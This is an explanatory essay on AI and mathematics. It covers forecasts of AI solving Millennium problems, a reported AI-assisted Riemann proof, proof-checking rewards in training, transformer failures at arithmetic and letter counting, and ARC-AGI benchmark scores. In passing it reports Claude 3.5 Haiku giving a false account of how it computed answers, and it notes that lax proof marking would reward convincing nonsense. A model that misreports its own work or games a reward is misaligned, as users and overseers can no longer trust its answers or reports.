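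The full proof came three months later. Maynard may still have been right about the August methods, because Claude and Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, built on an argument that had settled a related problem in a different setting. Mowshowitz reports that the timeline in Alpöge's announcement runs from an OpenAI result of 6 October to 16 November.

### What forecasters expected of the Millennium problems

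*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who regularly make forecasts about AI. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. The round that included this question ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, and 277 experts took part (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

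A 60% chance by the end of 2040 works out to about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. Experts who expected AI to keep improving would have put the first year lower still. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes in 2026, about a year after the survey, so the typical expert probably saw that timing as unlikely but not impossible.

The 2035 date that Yudkowsky attributed to forecasters a week before the Riemann proof came from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. As recently as July, the site's date was in the 2040s. Mowshowitz warns that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026.

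A separate Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), also has a median of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. It covers any Millennium problem, but requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge's proof wouldn't count because he guided the AI. The forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030, so even a solution next year would not be far outside their expectations.

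Short-term forecasts varied. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* (2026) showed a 23% chance that Anthropic would solve a Millennium problem by December. Williams reports that LEAP's superforecasters later gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another by the end of the year. Williams also reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did no better, giving the proof a 0.05% chance within a 40-day window and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

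A forecaster who predicted a late date may have underestimated how fast AI would improve, rather than been misled by human difficulty. Tao came close to arguing from human difficulty in March, when he said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because solving them should take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. That describes what makes the hypothesis hard for people, but it is a reason to expect a late date for AI only if AI also finds such connections hard to make.

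### How a model learns to prove theorems

Mathematicians state problems and prove theorems in text and symbols, so a language model can write a whole proof without a laboratory or other equipment. Learning to write correct proofs is harder. One method is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem. If the problem has a known numerical answer, a simple program can compare the final answer of each attempt with it. If the task is to prove a theorem, the model can write its proof in Lean, whose core program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. Either way, a correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0.

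A common training method has a model attempt the same problem several times, then gives each attempt a score equal to its reward minus the average. Suppose a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125, so the success scores +0.875 and each failure scores −0.125. The method then makes choices like those in the successful attempt more likely, and those in the failures slightly less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so training requires many problems that the model can solve occasionally. As the model improves, problems that used to be too hard become useful practice.

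Training a model to write proofs requires very reliable marking, because correct proofs of hard theorems are rare. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, and the marker wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs. In 100,000 attempts, there will be about 100 correct proofs and 999 bad ones that pass. More than 90% of the rewards would go to bad proofs, and the model would learn to write convincing nonsense. A marker that never accepts a bad proof avoids this, even if the model almost always fails.

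Computers can also run many attempts in parallel. A single robot that took two minutes to fold a shirt would need almost four years of continuous work to make a million attempts.

A checker helps again when the trained model tackles a new problem. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has practically no chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error. If a checker tests each step and allows up to three tries, with independent errors, the chance of failing all three is 0.01³, or one in a million. The AI then completes the whole proof 99% of the time. This calculation is simplified, since an AI can also spend weeks on correct steps that lead nowhere, but it shows how an unreliable model could produce a reliable proof 17 million lines long.

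The checking of the Riemann proof shows how well this works. Mathlib already contained a carefully vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several other programs, written separately from Lean's own, then accepted the proof. All this took about a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities didn't have to trust Alpöge or Claude. By contrast, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that another mathematician had been reading for months. Within hours of its release, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

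Lean guarantees only what is stated in the code. Torres also describes a paper showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written proof.

### What human effort leaves out

People who rank problems by effort consider the training, insight and time they take. These don't indicate whether a program can check the answer or how easily a solver can try again. Lean can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the same rules as a proof that there are infinitely many primes, although the first took 167 years to find and the second is a standard classroom exercise. Williams suggests that AI might solve the toughest mathematics problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Most adults could plan one, but no program can check within seconds whether the guests will enjoy it.

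The breadth of knowledge required and the tedium of the work also make research hard for people, but they are much smaller obstacles for a language model. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that Alpöge's proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A person would need decades to learn all that, while a model can absorb much of the published literature in training. At First Proof, an AI solved one problem with a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious to try. Before reaching the August result, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work, with 60 copies of itself helping to check them.

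People had also tried less hard to find a proof than the long wait suggests. Howlett wrote in August that most serious mathematicians would never attempt the Riemann hypothesis because they saw it as a waste of precious time. A mathematician who spends a decade on an impossible problem can ruin their career, while a company that tries one with AI risks only some computing time.

### How much did Alpöge contribute?

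The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, argues that Claude couldn't have proved the Riemann Hypothesis alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months. Alpöge partly agrees. He writes that he steered the work towards combining two ideas and found the right setting for them, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end.

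This is a good reason not to count the proof as an independent achievement by AI. It explains less about why forecasts were late, because LEAP's question allowed substantial human involvement. AI had also done important work with much less help. Anthropic's staff offered Claude little more than encouragement on the August result, and Torres notes that most of the results in one count of OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt.

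Another objection is that hardly anyone can understand the proof. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge released only the code. But five days later, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and it passed every check. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide, but it is unfinished and rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. AI has therefore reached the milestone of proving the hypothesis, but explaining the proof to mathematicians is a separate milestone, which Aaronson expects to take years.

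Solving one famous problem also gives little indication of when the next will be solved. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve, remains open. Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, a prediction market's estimate of the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%, which he considers an overreaction.

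### Easy for machines, or just a lot of effort?

AI companies tried unusually hard at mathematics. Howlett describes First Proof as a response to their growing fixation on advanced mathematics as a benchmark. If they had put the same money and talent into another field, perhaps that field would have fallen first. Christiano's 2022 estimates allowed for the possibility that no one would make a serious attempt at the olympiad. Some of the forecasting error may therefore have come from misjudging what companies would choose to do.

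Effort doesn't produce equally fast progress in every field. Companies have also spent heavily on self-driving cars for many years, yet METR estimated that Tesla's driving software was improving about a fifth as fast as AI on software tasks. Cars can't safely learn from millions of crashes, and no program can verify in advance that a drive will be safe the way Lean verifies that a proof is correct.

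Mathematics suits AI well, but that wasn't enough by itself either. Programs that check proofs have existed for decades, but they didn't lead to famous theorems until companies had capable language models and the money to train them. People also had to make mathematics easier for machines. Marcus points out that hundreds if not thousands of people spent years building Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of formal mathematics. He sees this as a reason to doubt that the success will carry over to medicine or business, where nothing similar exists.

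In August, a team at Anthropic told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude soon gave up on the full problem, so a modest effort wasn't enough. By November, Alpöge had put in months of expert work and could build on new results, so comparing the two attempts can't separate the effects of effort and ability.

The two explanations, effort and ease of checking, overlap because companies have good reason to put money where progress is easy to measure. In mathematics they had a reliable reward for training and a famous list of unsolved problems they could use to advertise their results. Effort probably explains much of why the proof came in 2026 rather than several years later, and it produced results so quickly because mathematics is easy to check.

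## Why did neural networks fail at exact arithmetic and letter counting?

Language models made mistakes in long multiplication and letter counting because they answered in a single pass, using methods learned from examples. The computers running them could do both tasks perfectly, but the models couldn't use that ability. By late 2026, a model could avoid most of these failures by writing out the steps or running a short program.

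### The calculator intuition

Computers have done exact sums since the 1940s, and an AI is a computer program, so people may expect AI to be best at sums and counting. This calculator intuition sometimes conflicts with difficulty projection. Someone who projects human difficulty onto AI expects it to find long multiplication hard, while someone who thinks of calculators expects it to find this easy. Both expect AI to be able to count the letters in a word.

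The evidence that people hold the calculator intuition is indirect. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people trust algorithms more with tasks that seem objective than with those that seem subjective, and few tasks are more objective than addition. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants also seemed to believe that machines are good at mathematics. But neither study tested whether people expect a language model to add like a calculator.

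The intuition confuses the chip with the network that runs on it. To produce one token, a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers set by training) performs roughly 14 billion multiplications and additions, all of which the chip does reliably. However, those operations work out which token should come next, and none of them is the sum that the user typed. The network gets that sum right only if training has set its parameters to values that produce the right digits.

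### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the internal computation Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59 without writing any steps. Two paths worked in parallel. One estimated the total at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Combining the two gave 95.

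The method works because the estimate only has to be right to within a few units. For example, the only whole number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5 is 95. Longer sums need a more accurate estimate relative to their size. For two eight-digit numbers, it would have to be nearly exact, with an error of no more than about five parts in a hundred million.

When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned from text written by people how to explain addition, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

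Other models have learned other methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add them by a procedure similar to turning the hands of a clock. On a ten-hour clock, for example, moving forward nine hours from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of 6 + 9 = 15.

### Why multiplication is harder

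Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 small products, and the carries link them together. Take 8331 × 5015. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃. For column k of the answer, the school method adds up the products that belong there and the carry from the column before:

total in column k = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

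The last digit of the total goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next column.

| Column | Products | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1×1 + 3×5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
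| 5 | 3×5 + 8×0 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 41,779,965.

The digits at either end are fairly easy to guess, because the last depends only on 1 × 5 and the first follows from 8 × 5 = 40. A digit in the middle depends on almost everything to its right. If the total in column 2 had been 20 instead of 19, three digits of the answer would have changed, making it 41,780,065. A language model also normally writes a number from left to right, so it has to produce the leading 4 before writing any of the columns that the carries come from.

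Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%, and that accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew. They also trained GPT-3, an older model, on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new examples of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included the working. One training run cost $50,000 and continued long after the results had levelled off, but the model still couldn't multiply larger numbers.

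Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training instead of learning a general procedure. For instance, the models had picked up shortcuts for the first and last digits. People also find multiplication harder as the numbers get longer, so human difficulty was a better guide here than experience with calculators.

### A method that training didn't find

Bigger networks might have had room for a better method. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* using very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed series of layers, and theirs had only two. They trained these networks on just the questions and answers for 80,800 four-digit multiplications.

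The network got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the complete answers, so answers had, on average, one or two wrong digits out of eight. Such an answer can be very close. For example, writing 41,769,965 instead of 41,779,965 is an error of about 0.02%, which is acceptable in an estimate but not in a bank balance. The network quickly learned the first digit and the last two, then the third from the end, but never learned the four in the middle. A 12-layer network did no better.

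The two-layer network did learn to multiply when the researchers started with examples that showed the intermediate steps, then removed those steps in stages until only the question and answer were left. It got every test question right. Its first layer stored the products of pairs of digits, and its second layer collected the products needed for each column. Another two-layer network reached 99% accuracy after the researchers trained it to predict the running total in each column as well as the answer.

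Two layers were therefore enough to carry out the method, but the model didn't learn it through ordinary training. Size may still matter more than the 12-layer result suggests. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% accuracy after fine-tuning (extra training on one task).

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) attributes neural networks' failure at multiplication to a mismatch between the task and the network. Wei laid out the products of the digits on a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell repeatedly from its neighbours. The training numbers had at most six binary digits, but the network made no mistakes on 50 test pairs of numbers with 4,096 binary digits each, taking about 4,100 steps. Transformers given the same grid failed on numbers longer than those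 in their training data.

But Wei had supplied much of the method. The grid already contained the products, and the training showed the network the correct next state at every step. The experiment shows that a task can be very hard for one kind of network and easy for another, but not that a network could discover long multiplication by itself.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take one after another. A longer question gives each layer more work at the same time, but it doesn't add layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes the result as vast parallel computation with only limited serial computation.

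Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone has a long list of swaps to make, such as "swap cups 2 and 5". One person can work through the list in order. A team can go faster by merging each pair of consecutive swaps into a single rearrangement, then merging those rearrangements in pairs, and so on until one is left. Each round halves the list, so 64 swaps take six rounds and 1,024 take ten. A team limited to six rounds can't finish the longer list this way, however many people join.

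Layers are like rounds of merging, although a real layer can do more than one merge. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states formally that a single pass through a transformer is equivalent to a circuit of logic gates whose depth doesn't grow with the input's length. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) points out that whether such circuits can't handle every list of swaps depends on a widely believed conjecture in the theory of computation.

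A chain of thought lifts the limit because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, which then passes through all the layers again. A 32-layer model that answers immediately has only 32 layers in sequence to work with. If it writes 100 tokens of working first, it has more than 3,200. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem a circuit with T gates can solve. In its experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as combining rearrangements, the mathematical version of the cup problem.

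Multiplication is different because a very shallow circuit can do it if the circuit is wide enough, which is consistent with the success of the two-layer network. Depth alone therefore doesn't explain why models failed at multiplication. Written working probably helps mainly by breaking the task into pieces that a network can learn easily. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that written steps helped only on benchmarks that need many sequential steps, but its tests compared ways of answering and didn't cover training on worked steps.

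### Why "strawberry" was difficult

Many language models used to answer that "strawberry" contains two r's, when it has three. The usual explanation is that models receive tokens instead of letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) reports that GPT-4 splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry". Each token reaches the network as a number, so the question amounts to something like "How many r's are there in 212, 87, 4051?" (with invented numbers). The network can count the r's only if it has learned that these tokens contain one, none and two.

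A model has to learn the spelling of "strawberry" many times, because the way the word is split into tokens depends on the surrounding text. With a space in front, it becomes "stra" and "wberry", and capital letters produce other pieces. Rabe and colleagues list variants with different capitals and punctuation, which together involve 22 distinct tokens.

Developers use tokens because they save a lot of computation. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "The capital of Spain is Madrid", which takes 25 predictions letter by letter but only six with tokens. The paper also lists the tokens of "strawberry" as "str", "raw" and "berry", which contain four r's in total. The word has three, so people can make mistakes with it too.

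GPT-4o miscounted the r's in 1,188 of 7,790 English words (15.25%). After fine-tuning on a different set of words, it miscounted only 57 (0.7%). Fine-tuning on r also reduced its error rate for m from 11.8% to 1.6%, but its error rate for a only fell from 13.0% to 12.6%. A child who can count the r's in a word can also count the a's, so GPT-4o had learned something narrower than counting.

By late 2025, the leading models could answer the original strawberry question, but small changes to it still led to wrong answers. On 16 November 2025, Rabe and colleagues got wrong answers from ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini using misspelled words, made-up words and other variants. Gemini failed when they added an extra r to "strawberry" and inserted a stray parenthesis. These were selected examples, so they don't give a failure rate, though the researchers write that they weren't hard to find. They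 also present evidence that companies had trained recent models on the strawberry question, which would explain why models could answer it and still fail on close variants.

Rabe and colleagues tested the token explanation more directly by training small models that received each token along with its spelling. Accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6% to 27.4%. Hidden spelling was therefore part of the problem, but these models still gave the wrong count almost three quarters of the time.

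### When the right count doesn't reach the answer

Several studies from 2026 suggest that models often have the information they need but fail to use it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked small open models (two to nine billion parameters) how often a letter appears in a word. The correct answer was one, two or three, and the models had to give it immediately. Most did little better than the 33% expected from guessing, and several answered "1" almost every time.

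The researchers then trained probes, simple programs that try to read a fact from the numbers inside a network. In most layers, the probes read the correct count more than 80% of the time on words they hadn't seen in training, even when the model's answer was wrong. The last layers lowered the probability of the correct answer and raised that of a stock reply such as "1". Larger models had the same problem.

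*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) offers a slightly different explanation. The count is present inside the network, but in a form that the final step, which turns internal numbers into tokens, doesn't convert well. In both explanations, the network fails after it has worked out something very close to the answer.

Unlike the model, a probe is trained specifically to find the count, so being able to read a count from a network doesn't prove that the network ever uses it as a count. The finding about size may not extend to the largest models. GPT-4o got about 85% of its words right, but Conde and colleagues used a different mix of words, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

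Tokenization can't be the whole explanation, because models also miscount whole tokens. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five small models a list containing the word "apple" ten times, with each "apple" a single token. One model always answered 8 and another always answered 14. The model that had answered 14 got it right when commas separated the words.

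Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to particular blocks about nine tenths of the way through the networks. In the model that answered 14, the leading candidate before the last of these blocks was the correct answer, 10. In the model that answered 8, the leading candidate at that point was 12, which was already wrong. The phrase "overwriting the right answer" therefore fits the first model better than the second.

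Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, tested whether more tokens make counting harder. They asked seven larger models to count the items in lists of either common English words or random strings, which took about four times as many tokens per item. All seven models counted the random strings more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points, which is the opposite of what we would expect if splitting items into pieces caused the errors.

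Qwen 2.5-32B counted lists of ten common words correctly every time but lists of eleven only 5% of the time, because it tended to answer with an even number. When models gave the wrong count, probes could still recover the true one in 85% to 96% of cases.

This doesn't refute the token explanation for "strawberry". Random strings are more distinctive than common words, which may make them easier to tell apart. Ait Hou and colleagues also studied whole items, which a model can count without knowing how to spell them. Letter counting seems to involve at least two obstacles, because the network has to recover the spelling from the tokens and then use it to get the right answer.

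### Written steps and code

Models can avoid many of these errors by writing out the intermediate steps. A model can spell "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y" so that each letter has its own token, then keep a running tally. It can also do long multiplication column by column.

Each written step can still go wrong. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit products and about 2n column totals. The table shows the chance of a correct answer if any single mistake makes the answer wrong and the model never checks its work.

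| Digits in each number | Steps | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 79% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 120 | 30% | 89% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 440 | 1% | 64% | 96% |

A model that makes one mistake in a thousand steps will usually get a four-digit multiplication right, but it will fail on more than a third of 20-digit ones. Dziri and colleagues thought accumulated errors like these might limit transformers in general. But the limit depends heavily on how reliable each step is, and a model that checks its work can catch some of its mistakes.

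Code removes the problem almost completely. Leading AI models can easily write the one line of Python needed to count the r's in a word or multiply two 100-digit numbers exactly. Bai and colleagues noted in 2025 that some of the commercial models that multiplied long numbers correctly might already have been using tools.

*From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) says that models made the strawberry mistake "until recently". The variants from November 2025 fooled models that companies have since replaced with much stronger ones. As of late 2026, exact arithmetic and letter counting are easy for a leading AI system that can run code. But a transformer still has a fixed number of layers, and when it has to answer at once, it can get a long calculation wrong even if it can prove difficult theorems when it has time to write.

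### Does using a calculator count?

Whether a system that calls a calculator can "do arithmetic" depends on why someone is asking. A business that wants correct invoices has no reason to care whether the model or the calculator did the multiplication, just as it doesn't mind if its accountant uses a spreadsheet. For a forecast about such work, the relevant difficulty is how hard the task is for the whole system, including its harness.

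Dziri and colleagues wanted to know whether a network can learn a procedure and apply it to larger problems than it has seen. Giving the network a calculator would not answer that question. The question matters for tasks that have many steps and no existing program to do them, because the network has to carry out the procedure itself.

In ordinary use, the model has to identify when it needs a tool such as a calculator. Anthropic found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. A model that does this with a calculator available will give a wrong answer it could easily have avoided. A fair test would therefore give the system everyday requests, without hinting that it should use a tool, and count how often it gets the exact answer right.

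Tools also change how much an early failure should affect a forecast. Computers had done exact multiplication for decades, so developers could connect a model to a program that did it instead of waiting for the network to learn. Someone who saw GPT-4 get 41% of three-digit multiplications wrong in 2023 therefore couldn't conclude from that alone that AI was many years away from doing a company's accounts.

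## Why were simple visual puzzles hard for AI, and for how long?

Simple visual puzzles were hard for AI when each one had a new rule that the solver had to work out from very little evidence. The best-known set, from 2019, stayed hard for about five years. The third version of that set, released in March 2026, stayed hard for about six months. Some of the early failures on it happened because the test software discarded a model's reasoning after every move.

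### A new rule each time

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a person or program learns new skills, rather than by performance on one task. A program can become superhuman at Go through an enormous amount of practice, but that doesn't show how quickly it would learn a different game. Chollet's test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles that practice and general knowledge shouldn't help with.

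Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. People take about 30 seconds on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the tests.

In a 2020 competition, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, taking four years to improve from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, a level that language models would have reached in about 2080 at their earlier rate of improvement. With 172 times as much computing, o3 scored 87.5%.

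o3 was one of the first models to reason at length before answering. The foundation's explanation is that earlier models could only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, so making them bigger didn't help with a rule they had never seen. A model that reasons can propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another if it doesn't fit.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that have more complicated rules and take people about five minutes to solve. By December, the startup Poetiq had used GPT-5.2 to score 75% on the public puzzles, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on hidden puzzles without internet access.

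Practice may have helped models with these puzzles more than Chollet intended. A company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. While working on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor its colours. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that such training happened, intentionally or not, so the scores probably overstate how well the models handle completely new puzzles.

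### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a board of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to try the games. About ten people attempted each game, and it was kept only if at least two of them finished every level. The median successful attempt took about eight minutes.

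On this basis, the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least one person has finished each game. A typical person can't finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. Even if four in five people fail a game, there is a 62% chance that at least two of ten players will finish it.

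Measured by error rate, these games were harder for people than Dreyfuss and Raux's school problems, which the average person got wrong a third of the time. The games look easy partly because they require no training.

### Counting moves

The score for ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions an AI takes. If h is the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, and a is the number the AI took, then

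level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Only moves in the game count as actions, so the time an AI spends thinking between moves does not affect its score. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6%. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1.

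Suppose a game has five levels and people typically need ten moves for each. An AI completes the first two in ten moves each, the third in 20 and the fourth in 40, but never finishes the fifth. Its score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 4/15

That is about 27% for an AI that finished four levels out of five.

The baseline also leaves out everyone who failed the level, so the average person doesn't score 100% either. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. When the test came out, the foundation contrasted humans solving 100% of the games with AI scoring below 1%. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people had finished, while the AI figure measures efficiency. A like-for-like comparison would have been closer to 48% against 1%, still a very large gap.

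### From 0.5% to 100% in nine months

The official scores rose quickly after a slow start.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
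| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

For the first few months, newer models did no better on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported spring scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, no better than Opus 4.6 at launch. By September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

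People were still much cheaper. Astra's best run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game before bonuses.

Smaller systems improved too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 competition that ran an open model on one graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The system hadn't trained on the test games. While playing, it saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files to read later. Faisal reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

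### The model or its harness?

OpenAI's staff were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on games that some untrained people finish in eight minutes. The same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks. If AI and people found the same tasks difficult, a model that could solve that problem would have had little trouble with the games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to two features of the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn, although it could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record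 could hold only about 42 boards.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and ARC Prize doesn't accept results on the public games as a measure of progress. But ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on unpublished games, and the gap was even larger in percentage points. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness.

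Oddly, Astra's worst standard score came when it reasoned a little. It scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, twice as high. This may be because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

The 7.8% therefore reflected both the model and how it was connected to the test. Changing the settings roughly tripled the same model's score. But Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol without preserved reasoning, so the models also improved a great deal between July and September. Even with the better settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

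Some harnesses raise a model's score by doing part of the task for it. Researchers at Duke University tailored one to a few public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that such results partly measure the intelligence of the people who designed the harness.

Chollet objected to software made for the test. In a reply to OpenAI, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as testers state the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score separately. The standard harness is useful for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same simple interface.

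Preserving the models' reasoning seems fairer when comparing AI with people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. It is also closer to how customers use these models, so it gives forecasters a better guide to what AI can do in practice.

### Was it a problem with seeing?

People see the games as images, but the models received each board as text, so poor image recognition can't explain their low scores. The Duke result also suggests that the models could read the boards well enough, since Opus 4.6 nearly mastered one game once it had a suitable strategy.

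Tests that use real images did find weaknesses in perception. *Vision Language Models Are Blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) reported that four leading models averaged under 60% on tasks people find trivial, such as counting how many times two lines cross. Those models are now several generations old, but newer models still scored close to chance at mentally rotating shapes in the 2026 LEVANTE-bench.

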